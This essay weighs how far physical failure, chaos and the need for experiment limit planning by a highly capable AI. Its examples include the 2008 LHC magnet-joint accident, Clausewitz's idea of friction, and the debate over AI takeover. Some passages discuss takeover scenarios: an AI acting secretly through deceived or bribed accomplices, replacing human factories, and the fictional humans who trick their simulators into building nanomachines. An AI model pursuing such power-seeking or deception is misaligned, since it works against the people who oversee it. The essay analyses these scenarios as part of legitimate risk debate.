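# Physical failure, imperfect models and the limits of planning by AI

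## The question and the terms it needs

Every plan relies on a description of the world, such as a map, a budget, a set of drawings or a computer simulation. After a plan is chosen, engines can fail, the weather can change and materials can differ from their specification. How much of this a planner can foresee or absorb is an old question in war and engineering. A planner here is the person, organisation or AI system that chooses the actions. Progress in artificial intelligence has made the question more important, because many forecasts, both hopeful and fearful, assume that a system that reasons far better than people would also get far more done.

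The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator near Geneva, is one example. It started up on 10 September 2008, some 25 years after its conception, and the first beam showed that the magnets, their alignment and the cooling all worked. Nine days later, engineers were raising the current in one sector when a soldered joint between two magnets, one of some 10,000 such joints in the machine, overheated. CERN Courier's *The subtle side of superconductivity* (2010) reports that the joint had a resistance of about 220 billionths of an ohm, while the specification allowed 0.6 billionths. The current heated the joint, the heat raised its resistance, and the higher resistance produced more heat, until an electric arc punctured the vessel that held the liquid helium. The accident damaged about 750 metres of the machine and delayed the physics programme by more than a year. The director general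 of CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, called the incident "unforeseen".

The physics behind the machine was right, and after repairs it ran, though at first with beams of half the intended energy. Would a much more intelligent planner have avoided the lost year? If so, could enough intelligence prevent physical failures in general, or would some still happen however intelligent the planner was?

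### Friction and related terms

The usual word for the trouble is friction, which comes from *On War* by the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz. It refers to the many small difficulties that make action in war harder than it looks on paper: "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult." *On War* gives the example of a traveller who expects to cover the last two stages of the day's journey by post-horse, four or five leagues on a good road. At the last station but one, the traveller finds no horses, or bad ones, then meets hills, poor roads and a dark night, and is glad to arrive at all. An army meets the same kind of difficulty on a larger scale, as when fog keeps a report from reaching the general or rain turns a three-hour march into an eight-hour one.

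Clausewitz adds that an army looks like one machine but consists of individuals, any of whom can cause a delay. Friction is therefore present throughout the army, and everywhere in contact with chance, rather than concentrated at a few points as in mechanics. The military historian Martin van Creveld similarly argues that the more people a task involves, the worse friction is likely to be.

Clausewitz thinks a general can overcome some friction but not all of it. A good general must know about friction in order to overcome it "where that is possible", and must not expect a precision that friction rules out. This knowledge comes from experience and can't be learned from theory alone. Clausewitz compares the theorist to a swimming master who teaches the strokes on dry land. Later writers call such know-how tacit knowledge, meaning that people use it but have not written it down, and often cannot.

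Clausewitz also uses "friction" in a wider sense. In *Concluding Remarks*, the chapter that closes Book One, he groups danger, bodily exertion, information and friction together as a "general friction", which includes both lying informants and broken axles. A physical contingency is narrower. It is an event in the material world that the planner did not allow for, such as a breakdown, a storm or a bad batch. This definition includes the LHC joint failure but not an informant's lie.

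Execution risk is the chance that a plan fails when carried out even though its reasoning is sound. This risk also exists in tasks that involve no physical action. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separate planning (deciding which steps to take, and in what order) from execution (carrying them out), and test only execution. They gave language models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, named a word at each turn, and asked for a running total. The models had the plan and all the facts. Nearly all of them got the first step right almost every time, but after 15 turns even the best model in that test had kept a correct total in fewer than half its runs. Models that reason before they answer did far better, and GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. So more capable models can overcome some execution failures that seem persistent.

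Robotics has the most exact vocabulary for the case in which the planner's model is at fault. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish two gaps. The reality gap is the difference between how a simulator says the world behaves and how it does behave. They measure it as an average, over the situations a robot meets in reality, of the distance between the simulator's prediction of what happens next (and of what the sensors will report) and the truth. The performance gap concerns one particular control policy, that is, one rule for turning what the robot knows into what it does. If J is the total reward the policy can expect, then

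performance gap = | J in simulation − J in reality |.

The size of the reality gap does not by itself determine how much worse a policy performs in the real world than in simulation. A robust policy can perform equally well in both even if the simulator is crude. A policy can also score very well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's errors, and then even a small reality gap causes a large drop in performance. This is why Aljalbout and colleagues hold that a perfect simulator is neither practical nor necessary.

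Wrong physics and wrong sensor readings are the obvious sources of a reality gap. *Physical AI* (2026) adds two less obvious ones. Training may not have covered the objects and starting positions that the robot will encounter, or the simulator may count a failure as a success. For example, the planner may correctly predict that a part will be pushed to the right depth, but the part would not hold in a real fixture.

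The last distinction is between reducible uncertainty, which more data or thought would remove, and irreducible uncertainty, which would remain for any planner. If a robot simulator uses the wrong value for a floor's friction, the uncertainty is reducible because somebody can measure the floor. Turbulent air involves irreducible uncertainty. Aljalbout and colleagues class it among chaotic phenomena, which depend so sensitively on their starting conditions that even a perfect model cannot reproduce them, because measurements of the starting state are never exact. Many cases fall in between. A worn gearbox can be measured, but it keeps wearing, so the measurement gradually becomes less accurate.

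### How small risks add up

Clausewitz's traveller met several small troubles in a row, and the chance of completing a plan without any such trouble is simple to calculate. Suppose a plan has n steps, all of which must work, and each works with probability p, independently of the others. The whole plan then works with probability pⁿ. For 100 steps at 99% each, that is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% each, it is about 90%. The same calculation applies to the joints of the LHC. If each of 10,000 joints had only a one in 10,000 chance of being bad, the chance that none was bad would still be about 37%.

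Students of government know this calculation from Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky's *Implementation*, a study of a federal development programme in Oakland, California. They counted the points at which somebody had to give a clearance, and showed that the chance of success falls sharply as the number of clearances grows, even when each one is very likely. *The EDA in Oakland*, which looks back at the case, quotes their verdict that the causes of failure were "of a prosaic and everyday character".

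Sinha and colleagues draw a more optimistic conclusion from the same formula by calculating how long a plan can be before its chance of success drops to some level s. The answer is ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For even odds, that means 69 steps when each step is 99% reliable and 693 when each is 99.9% reliable. Once steps are already reliable, a small improvement in each allows a much longer plan.

All this assumes that a failed step is final, which in most human work it is not. People notice that the horses are missing and hire others. If a planner notices and repairs a fraction r of failed steps, the failure rate per step falls from (1 − p) to (1 − p)(1 − r). If it repairs nine in ten failures, the success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, and a hundred-step plan's chance of success rises from 37% to 90%, although no step has become easier. Much of the disagreement about capable planners is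 about how large r would be, which depends on how often they would notice a failure in time and whether they could still repair it.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, show how well a system can recover from errors under good conditions. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks one at a time between three pegs. With 20 disks, it takes just over a million moves, and a model that errs on 1% of moves will fail on average after about a hundred. The researchers gave each move to several separate calls of a small language model and accepted an answer only when it led every rival by three votes. The system finished without a mistake. If a single call is right with probability p, a lead of k votes picks the right move with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ), so each additional vote of lead cuts the error by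 a large factor, and the lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

But the conditions were very favorable. The prompt contained a correct strategy, and a wrong vote did no harm because no disk moved until the voting was over. A physical step usually takes effect the first time it is tried. A technician can inspect a solder joint and redo it, but cannot make it three times and then choose the majority result.

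Researchers disagree about how well AI agents recover from mistakes in ordinary computer work. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that success on a set of mostly software tasks fell with task length roughly as the product rule predicts, as if an agent ran a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human. Ord took this as a sign that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. In 2026 Ord withdrew the claim that the risk is constant and concluded that it declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that curves of success rate against task length cannot establish whether agents recover well or poorly.

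An invented example shows why. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance for a hard one. It completes 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks, where a single constant risk would give 25%. The second hour looks safer than the first, though the risk never changes during any task. Zhao's remedy is to run each task twice. If the risk on each task is constant, the agent should succeed in both runs of a one-hour task as often as in one run of a two-hour task, which is 41% of the time in this example. In one release of the data behind this debate, the five leading models succeeded in both runs more often than in one run of a task twice as long, which suggests that the risk rises during a task. But this may mean only that human working time is a loose measure of difficulty, and in another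 release the result depends on how the human times were obtained.

The remaining assumption is independence, which means that each step works or fails regardless of what happened to the others. This is often false because of a common cause, a single event that makes several parts of a plan fail together. Huseby and Dahl, in the University of Oslo lecture notes *STK3405*, prove that if parts tend to fail together, assuming independence makes a chain look less reliable than it is and a set of backups look more reliable. If the only thing that can stop any of the hundred steps in the earlier example is one storm with a 1% chance of arriving, each step still works 99% of the time, but so does the whole chain, because the steps either all work or all fail.

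Failures with a common cause do the most harm in systems that rely on backups. The lecture notes *Common Cause Failures* (2005) give the example of ten redundant components, each with a 1% chance of failure, any one of which would keep the system working. If they fail independently, the chance of losing all ten is 10⁻²⁰. If there is also a one in ten thousand chance of a common cause disabling all ten, the chance of losing them all rises to about one in ten thousand, and extra components do almost nothing to reduce it below that.

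Repair is a kind of backup, so the same warning applies to r. Suppose that in a fifth of failures the cause also disables the repair, as when a storm stops both the lorry and the mechanic. The hundred-step plan then succeeds about 76% of the time instead of 90%. Voting has the same weakness. Meyerson and colleagues found that overlong or badly formatted answers tended to be wrong together, and discarded them before counting votes.

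### What a planner may lack

When a plan meets a physical contingency, it helps to ask what the planner lacked. It may have been a fact that nobody had recorded, or a correct model, even though the facts were available. Or the planner may have known enough but lacked the time or means to act. The LHC fault involved all three.

Nobody had a record of that joint's resistance. Samples tested by CERN during production averaged a comfortably low 0.2 billionths of an ohm, but testing samples is a poor way to find one bad joint in 10,000. Studying the drawings would not have revealed it either. Thought could have suggested a measurement, though, so the second lack mattered too. The day before the accident, sensors registered a warming of 0.04 degrees near the joint. According to CERN Courier, this was a clear sign of abnormal heat, and engineers now use the method to find bad joints. But only after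 the accident did they recognise the sign and understand how a gap in the surrounding copper, together with missing solder, lets a joint melt. Better interpretation of the data might have led someone to stop the test.

The means to prevent the failure were also lacking. The protection system for these connections was set to react at one volt, but the bad joint at first produced only about two thousandths of a volt. By the time the system reacted, the joint was giving off nearly nine kilowatts, and the arc followed within a second. Understanding the fault at that point could not help, because the only useful action was installing a more sensitive detector, which had to be done months earlier.

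Intelligence helps most directly with a missing model. It can make up for a missing fact only if the fact has left traces or someone can measure it, and it can make up for missing means only in advance. How often real failures are of each kind is a historical question, and people have defended four different answers to it.

One answer is that the physical world limits any planner. *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (Adam Elkus, 2023) extends this view to the social world, arguing that intelligence is itself subject to friction. The opposite answer is that most failures come from missed signs, poor models and thin margins, so greater intelligence would remove most of them. A third is that a more able planner masters the old failures, then attempts harder things and meets new failures there. A fourth is that an AI system could avoid the problem by gaining power through computers, money and persuasion,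 without physical action of its own.

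## The view that the physical world limits any planner

Several arguments support the view that the physical world limits any planner, but they would prove different things. An argument may establish a permanent ceiling on any planner's performance. It may establish only a delay, because a physical process takes time, or only a cost, because the planner can succeed by paying for more tests, materials or helpers.

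### Tasks with a low ceiling

Heninger and Johnson (2023) make the case for a permanent ceiling in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. They imagine a superintelligence with unlimited thinking power, memory and computing, subject only to the laws of physics, and ask how far it could outdo people at a given task, a distance they call headroom. A task has little headroom if it is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, or if it is so hard that even unlimited thought brings little skill. They say a task of the second kind has a low ceiling.

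A companion page, AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), illustrates this with three games. Almost everyone learns as a child how to force a draw at tic-tac-toe, so a superintelligence could hardly do better. Chess left much more room for improvement, and the best computers have been stronger than the best humans since 1997. At pinball, nobody can plan the next shot if the ball will bounce more than a few times, because its motion is chaotic. Heninger (2023) calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk, so after 12 bounces an error the size of an atom grows as large as the disks. A more intelligent player can't overcome this, because the calculation would need a more precise measurement than physics allows.

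Heninger and Johnson conclude that intelligence brings diminishing returns wherever success depends on predicting a chaotic system. But they also write that many tasks still leave ample room to outperform humans, and that a superintelligence might find patterns in chaotic systems that people have missed.

If the argument is sound, as it seems to be for pinball, the limit on prediction is permanent, but a planner can often get a good result without the prediction. AI Impacts notes that a machine could beat people at pinball by reacting faster, or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table. A reader who replied to Heninger under *You can't predict a game of pinball* thought that control usually works this way, since a sensible planner avoids situations that require a perfect forecast. An airline can't predict next month's storms, but it can carry spare fuel and divert.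 *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* likewise accepts that chaos limits a superintelligence, but argues that the limits wouldn't stop it from outsmarting humanity.

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence matters most for short-term goals, where detailed prediction is possible, and that people with narrow AI tools could therefore compete with a superintelligence over the long term. Their evidence includes Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts doubts the conclusion because chief executives may also need charisma, which would explain the same data, and because people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable. On this reading, chaos makes a superintelligence's lead smaller than one might expect, but not close to zero.

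### Dependence on other people

Heninger and Johnson also suspect that some human behaviour is inherently unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. Adam Elkus, writing in The New Atlantis, reaches a similar view by looking at politics. His main example is the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which Vladimir Putin planned largely alone and in secret. To learn who would fight and who would collaborate, Putin depended on informants, spies and senior officers, who had reasons to report what their superiors wanted to hear. Elkus argues that a planner so far from the action is unlikely to notice the deception until it is too late. An AI with no body that worked through bribed or deceived accomplices would be in much the same position.

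People also adapt to systems meant to steer them. Elkus describes Uber and Lyft drivers who colluded to trigger price surges in the software that managed them, and an internet full of fake users producing fake clicks. A machine that studied people through such data would draw many false conclusions.

All this shows that working through people has drawbacks and risks. It doesn't show that they set a fixed limit on what a planner can do, because a planner can check reports against one another or against satellite photographs, and can discount those from subordinates who are afraid to bring bad news. Elkus blames the failure in Ukraine partly on bad military planning and badly mistaken beliefs about Ukrainian resistance, which a better planner might have avoided. Elkus also concedes that the argument does not decisively refute stories of AI takeover. It does show that in those stories, only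 the humans tend to face friction.

### Decades of trial and error

In *Contra EY*, Sokolsky (2022) disputes the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that a sufficiently intelligent system could design and build devastating technology quickly. Sokolsky objects that this view leaves out the time needed for trial and error. Some engineering projects have been very fast, but they built on decades of earlier work. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet fighter in 143 days, and Moderna made the first batch of its Covid vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus. Technologies with little earlier work to build on took much longer.

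| Technology | Years, by Sokolsky's count | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 27 | The Wright brothers' first work to mass manufacture |
| Submarine | 63 | The *Nautilus* of 1800 to a submarine able to sink a warship |
| Atomic bomb | 40 | Einstein's paper on relativity to Hiroshima |
| mRNA vaccine | 36 | First synthesis in 1984 to mass manufacture |
| LED lighting | 30 or more | Experimental device to commercial lighting |
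| Digital photography | About 30 | Development to beating film on cost and quality |

An AI would run on computers that can't move and would need people to carry out its experiments, so Sokolsky expects it to face similar timescales "no matter how smart". Sokolsky forecasts that it will be at least 30 years before an AI could rely on robots instead of people for its supplies, but thinks Yudkowsky's prediction will probably come true after that. Even if the argument is correct, it implies only a delay.

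The table measures calendar time, much of which was not spent waiting for experiments. Einstein published in 1905, but nobody knew of nuclear fission until the end of 1938, so for the first 33 years there was no bomb project for physical work to delay. The bomb followed in less than seven years. Physical work did take time in the last few of those years, because the United States had to build huge plants to separate uranium and produce plutonium. Commenters on *Contra EY* object that submarines developed slowly partly because there was little pressure to improve them. The figure for aircraft is too long, because the countries fighting the First World War built them by the tens of thousands within 15 years of the first flight. The dates for LEDs and digital cameras mark when they became good and cheap enough for a mass market, which was after they first worked.

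What matters is how much of the time was physical waiting. Suppose a technology took T years, a share w of that time was waiting that no thought could shorten, and an AI does everything else s times faster. The new time is

wT + (1 − w)T/s.

With T at 30 years and s at 100, the answer is about 6 years if a fifth of the time was spent waiting and about 24 years if four fifths was. Sokolsky's histories don't include w, so they are consistent with either answer. w can also change, because a planner that can run twenty experiments side by side, or choose the two that matter, waits less than the original inventors did.

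How much faster design can speed up a project can change along the way, as it did with Moderna's vaccine. After the first 45 days, trials in volunteers took most of the rest of 2020. A faster designer could have saved at most a few weeks, unless it had also found a quicker way to show that the vaccine was safe and effective.

Sokolsky also cites economists who found that research effort on computer chips had risen 18-fold since 1971 while the growth rate of chip density stayed about the same. Sokolsky infers that an AI, too, would need ever more resources for each further step. Even so, progress could still be very fast for as long as the supply of AI researchers grew faster than the difficulty of the problems.

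### Factories, supply chains and robots

To survive without people, an AI would have to replace the work they do. Sokolsky illustrates how much work that is with *I, Pencil*, a pamphlet on the many trades that go into making a common pencil. The wood needs saws, lorries and railways, the graphite comes from Sri Lanka by ship, and the lacquer starts with castor beans. Sokolsky estimates that tens of millions of people contribute. An AI that turned on humanity before it could do this work itself would lose its own electricity and spare parts.

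*Contra EY* quotes an engineer, writing as anonymousaisafety, on whether an AI could take over existing factories. The engineer says that no factory on Earth is fully autonomous and that the highly automated ones make a specific set of products. Somebody has to adjust the machinery physically before it can make anything else, even if an AI buys the factory or outbids its other customers. People also bring in raw materials, carry unfinished goods between lines, and test or assemble the result. 3D printers don't solve the problem, because they handle only certain shapes and materials and usually make parts that still need cleaning up and joining. An AI would therefore need a new kind of factory before it could make arbitrary products, and it would have to build that factory with today's machines and today's delivery times for parts.

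Even a factory with the right equipment can be slow. The engineer estimates that complex chips take roughly 14 to 24 weeks to go from raw material to finished product. Manufacturers keep the line full, so customers rarely notice the delay unless demand jumps. A design that needed five successive versions, each waiting for results from the last, would spend between 16 and 28 months on the line even if the design work took no time. The engineer expects that a superintelligence could shorten the cycle, but does not know whether it could get it down to 10 weeks or to one. Shortening it would also take time, because it would require designing and installing new machines.

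This seems to me the most solid of the arguments for delay, since it rests on how machines work today rather than on an analogy with past inventors. Its force depends on the planner's goal. Mass production needs the whole chain, but as one commenter on *Contra EY* points out, a few units of a special device might need only a workshop. An AI with willing human partners could use the existing workforce instead of having to replace it first. The 30-year forecast applies mainly to an AI that must become independent of people, perhaps in secret.

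Sokolsky's remarks about robots have aged less well. According to *Contra EY*, the 2022 machines made by Boston Dynamics, a company known for videos of acrobatic robots, ran pre-programmed routines on courses that people had designed and could not cope with unknown terrain. The dog-like models lasted 90 minutes on a battery. A commenter asked at the time whether the robots were really pre-programmed or were given a route and dodged obstacles themselves. In November 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) described self-driving cars as safer than human drivers, and a car in ordinary traffic cannot follow a fixed routine. Driving is easier than factory work in one respect, since a car has to avoid touching things and a factory robot has to handle them, but the cars show that the inability to act outside a prepared course was a limit of the 2022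 products rather than of machines in general. Battery life matters little on a factory floor where a robot can plug in. Sokolsky's point about quantity is stronger. Running the world's supply chains would take so many robots that they would have to be made in factories, and people would have to build those factories first.

### The need for experiment

The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives a more general reason why thought alone can't produce progress in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, his Understanding AI review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares write that engineers grow AI systems without understanding what they are growing, and that if evolution ran again from a similar start, nobody could predict the results in detail. Lee accepts this and uses it to dispute their claim that a superintelligence might master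 the design of living things within a week. He argues that if some systems are too complex to predict however clever one is, organisms are surely among them, and so are battles and elections. Cleverer people think of better experiments, but the results still surprise them, so the time and resources needed to gain experience limit progress more than a lack of intelligence does.

Lee used the example of a rocket in an exchange with readers of an earlier article in Understanding AI. A million AIs thinking at a hundred times human speed could design a rocket far faster than a human team, but somebody would still have to build and test it. No computer will simulate a launch atom by atom, so the simulation must simplify, and only comparing it with a real test shows whether the simplifications were right. The real rocket may also differ from the simulated one because a supplier gave the wrong specification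 for a part. The LHC failed in a similar way, because a joint had hundreds of times the permitted resistance.

A reader replied that engineers can build a skyscraper that stands without first having a series of them collapse. Their models are good enough for even a new design to succeed the first time, because earlier tests and buildings supplied the data. An AI could learn from the same records and inspect suspicious parts. To outmanoeuvre people, it would only need to get by with few tests and run them quickly.

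I think the reader is right about skyscrapers, and Lee is right about where the knowledge came from. Somebody tested the steel and measured the wind, and later designers reuse the results. Similarly, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over decades, and it now saves biologists many experiments of the same kind. Sokolsky objected in 2022 that it could not handle complexes of several proteins or the small molecules that bind to them. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts both. More intelligence can thus extract more from old experiments than their makers did, but not information that no experiment recorded, so a planner working with unfamiliar materials or conditions still has to pay for tests and wait for the results. Lee's argument supports the view that this expense and delay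 grow with the novelty of the plan, but it gives no reason to expect a fixed limit.

### Limits set by people and organisations

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI methods may improve very fast while their effects on society arrive over decades, because people, organisations and institutions change slowly. They distinguish the invention of methods from the development of useful products, and both from the adoption of those products by people and firms. People often cite the essay in support of physical limits, but its main claim is about how slowly society adapts to AI.

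Their historical model is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, electric motors did little to raise measured productivity. The gains came when factory owners rearranged whole buildings around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers. The owners had been held back by the need to find out by experiment how to organise a factory around the motor, not by the motor's physics.

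Some of the limits in the essay involve the physical world. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving allowed more realistic trials, which produced better data. This took more than two decades because developers could not run as many trials as they liked when a mistake might kill somebody. Drug tests and economic policies raise the same difficulty, and Narayanan and Kapoor think societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let AI developers scale up such experiments rapidly. This limit depends on what people will tolerate, so it would not restrain a planner indifferent to casualties, although such a planner might still have to hide them.

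One part of the essay does claim something like a low limit on performance. Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own interests both involve a large "irreducible error", and that trained people are already close to the limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform such people, especially teams with simple tools. This prediction depends on both claims. Heninger and Johnson can use chaos theory to show that some errors are irreducible, but finding out whether people already perform near the limit requires measurement.

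Kapoor and colleagues restate the position in their November 2026 essay announcing a research organisation to study such bottlenecks. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect the pace to depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They give the example of medicine, where optimists say superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases and sceptics answer that clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptics about the bottleneck and ask how to widen it, for instance by testing drugs partly in computer simulation or by reforming the regulators.

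Most of their limit is therefore a delay that people could choose to shorten. But no reform could remove all of the time a trial takes. If doctors want to know whether a drug keeps patients alive for five years, they must wait five years, unless an earlier sign, such as a change in the blood, reliably predicts the outcome. Finding such a sign takes intelligence, and confirming that it is reliable requires data from patients whom researchers have already followed for the full five years.

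## The view that greater intelligence removes most failures

Some people argue that greater intelligence would remove most failures because people overlook so many warning signs. CERN's engineers had a temperature reading that pointed to the bad joint a day before it failed, but they did not recognise the warning. If most failures give such signs, a planner that drew more from the same data would prevent most of them. Those who hold this view add that a good planner can choose plans that need no forecast, and that a large population of AI workers could run far more tests than people can.

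### A universe inferred from a few frames

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the argument about data through a story, *That Alien Message* (2008). In its world, the average person has an IQ of 140 by our standards, and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, stars all over the galaxy begin to change in brightness, yet the changes reach Earth at regular intervals, one every second. Each star becomes either brighter or dimmer by a factor of exactly 256. People record each brightening as a one and each dimming as a zero, and look for a pattern.

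When they cut the sequence into groups of 32 bits, neighbouring groups are similar. The second differs from the first in only 7 bits. After about five hours, at the 16,385th bit, the sequence roughly starts to repeat. Since 16,384 is 32 times 512, the groups seem to form rows of 512, and the full message fills 256 rows. It looks like a picture, except that groups side by side are more alike than groups one above the other, which would not happen in an ordinary flat picture.

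After some years two explanations remain. The grid may show objects in a space of five dimensions, or it may be a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule. Complicated models can fit any data after the fact, so scientists show gifted students only the first 32 rows and ask them to predict the other 224. Ten years later a second grid arrives. Its first 128 bits are consistent with small movements of the objects in five dimensions and look nothing like what the automaton theories predicted. The third grid shows how the movements change speed, and physicists have to revise their equations heavily. The fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

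Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using sensory data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though it might think Newton's mechanics more likely.

The story's ending concerns physical action. The senders turn out to be slow, rather dim beings who run our universe as a simulation. In three of their days, which last half a billion years for the humans, the humans trick one of them into mixing vials of chemicals that assemble themselves into tiny machines. This part supports the story's moral less well, because the humans first read the senders' physics papers and so rely on experiments that others had done. They test their design only in simulation, and its success at the first attempt is Yudkowsky's choice as the writer, not evidence that such a design would work.

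### The limit on what data can reveal

Yudkowsky accepts that finite data can support only so much inference. One more bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining hypotheses, weighted by their probability. To see why, suppose the bit will be a one if the truth lies within some share q of the hypotheses, and a zero otherwise. With probability q the observer sees a one and discards the other 1 − q. With probability 1 − q the observer sees a zero and discards q. The expected share discarded is

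q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q),

which reaches its maximum of one half when q is one half. A lucky bit can do better. If q is 10%, a one removes 90% of the hypotheses, but it turns up only one time in ten, and the average is 18%.

Suppose that about a million hypotheses are equally likely and the observer wants to be sure of finding the right one. Nineteen bits can form only 524,288 patterns, so some hypotheses would share a pattern. Twenty bits can form 1,048,576, which is enough. The observer therefore needs at least 20 bits, and 20 suffice only if each one halves the number of remaining hypotheses. If each bit has a 10% chance of being wrong, it carries only about 0.53 of a bit of information, and the observer needs at least about 38 of them.

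Twenty bits is very little. Each grid in the story has more than four million bits, and although most repeat what the others show, about 4,000 would be new even if only one in a thousand were. So the limit on what can be learned from data is far above what human scientists achieve. It is uncertain how close a real machine could get to that limit. Yudkowsky's ideal is Solomonoff induction, a procedure that considers every hypothesis a computer could represent, favours the simpler ones and updates on the evidence. It would take infinite computing power. Yudkowsky would bet, though not at extreme odds, that no superintelligence will come remotely close to using its data efficiently.

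Yudkowsky also accepts that data carry no information about a fact if they are statistically independent of it, and for broken machines this condition matters more than the number of bits. For example, drawings, textbooks on metal fatigue and the repair records of similar pumps may show that one such pump in a thousand has a crack. If nothing in the data depends on whether a particular pump is cracked, the probability for that pump stays at one in a thousand however long the planner thinks. The planner needs data from the pump itself to settle the question, though a single bit would be enough.

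A better planner can still get that bit of information with fewer tests. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 pumps has a crack, and a pressure test can check any group of pumps at once. Testing the pumps one at a time will take about 500 tests on average, while testing half of the remaining suspects each time will take ten. Once a machine is running, a fault is also rarely completely independent of everything that can be measured, because a cracked pump may sound different or use more power. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for faults like the LHC's bad joint, where a sensor already records some effect. If no sensor records one, a more intelligent planner can help only by working out where to put a sensor.

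### titotal's reply

In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal disputed the webcam claim. Yudkowsky, as titotal reads him, meant that three frames of the apple would make Newton's law of gravity highly probable, and that one frame and a picture of a blade of grass would make general relativity fairly likely.

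The frames don't contain the necessary evidence. Two falling apples attract each other, but if they weighed 100 grams each and were half a metre apart, the attraction would move each one only about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is a tenth of that, because of an arithmetic error.) A gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder than this attraction does. In the frames, the apples would speed up equally and not visibly approach each other, which if anything counts against the idea that masses attract. To measure the attraction between two objects in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish needed a ball of some 160 kilograms, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

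Watching for longer would add little, because once 20 frames have shown a steady acceleration, the 21st only confirms it. Other explanations fit equally well, since the camera could be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground could exert the same pull on everything. titotal also included two pictures for readers to study, one of an apple and one of grass, and later revealed that both were made by computer graphics programs with neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's in their code.

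This refutes the claim that a few frames could establish a law of gravity, but not Yudkowsky's actual wording, which says only that general relativity would be under consideration. One commenter pointed out that Newton's and Einstein's theories predict almost the same force between everyday objects, so the frames can't distinguish between them, and that Einstein's equations might seem just as simple to a mind fluent in the mathematics. titotal found the second point hard to believe, since Newton's law takes far fewer symbols to write and is much easier to compute. The commenter replied that a law can be simple to state and still be hard to compute.

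Whoever is right about simplicity, a planner needs to know how likely each hypothesis is. An engineer can consider the hypothesis that a pump is cracked without inspecting it, but has to know how likely the crack is to decide whether to shut down the plant. A good list of hypotheses helps in choosing what to measure. titotal concedes that an AI given the same experiments could have worked out the laws of physics much faster than people did, but argues that it could not have done so without the experiments.

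### Plans that work whatever happens

A planner doesn't always need to know the missing fact, just as an airline that carries spare fuel doesn't need next month's weather forecast. In reply to Heninger and Johnson's argument from chaos, one reader said that intelligence is less about predicting than about acting "to funnel the probability mass of the universe in intended directions". Another thought that a sensible user would ask a superintelligent adviser for plans that didn't rely on predicting the unpredictable.

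*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that if planning required good predictions of chaotic systems, humans could not plan successfully either, and they do. According to *You can't predict a game of pinball*, even professional pinball players score mostly from the predictable parts of the table, which makes for a rather boring game. Some tables release extra balls after a few of these predictable shots, and Heninger guesses that designers do this to bring the chaos back.

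Finding a better option can add more value than improving a forecast. Suppose a trader has goods that are worth 100 on delivery, and there is a 30% chance of a storm. A ship delivers the goods in fair weather and loses them in a storm, so using it is worth 70 on average. A lorry costs 10 more but always gets through, so using it is worth 90. With a perfect forecast, the trader would use the ship in fair weather and the lorry in a storm, which is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 90 = 97 on average. Thinking of the lorry therefore adds 20, and the perfect forecast adds another 7.

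The argument is convincing wherever there is an option like the lorry and the planner can accept its drawbacks. CERN found such an option after the accident. It ran the LHC at half energy, which kept the current low enough for any remaining doubtful joints to be safe but made the collisions weaker for several years. CERN chose this option only after learning about the danger. Spare capacity, slow start-up and the ability to stop give some protection against faults that nobody has thought of, but a planner who wants to protect against everything will spend a great deal or attempt very little.

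One reader went further and claimed that chaotic systems are especially easy to control. Since a tiny push can have a huge effect later, a planner with good enough measurements could steer such a system with very little force. Others answered that this works only while the planner keeps measuring and correcting, and that the system soon stops following the plan if contact breaks off. They added that an opponent with less intelligence but faster reactions could cancel out the pushes. Such a plan would replace the physical risk posed by an unpredictable system with the risk that the physical link to it fails.

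### Many workers and many experiments

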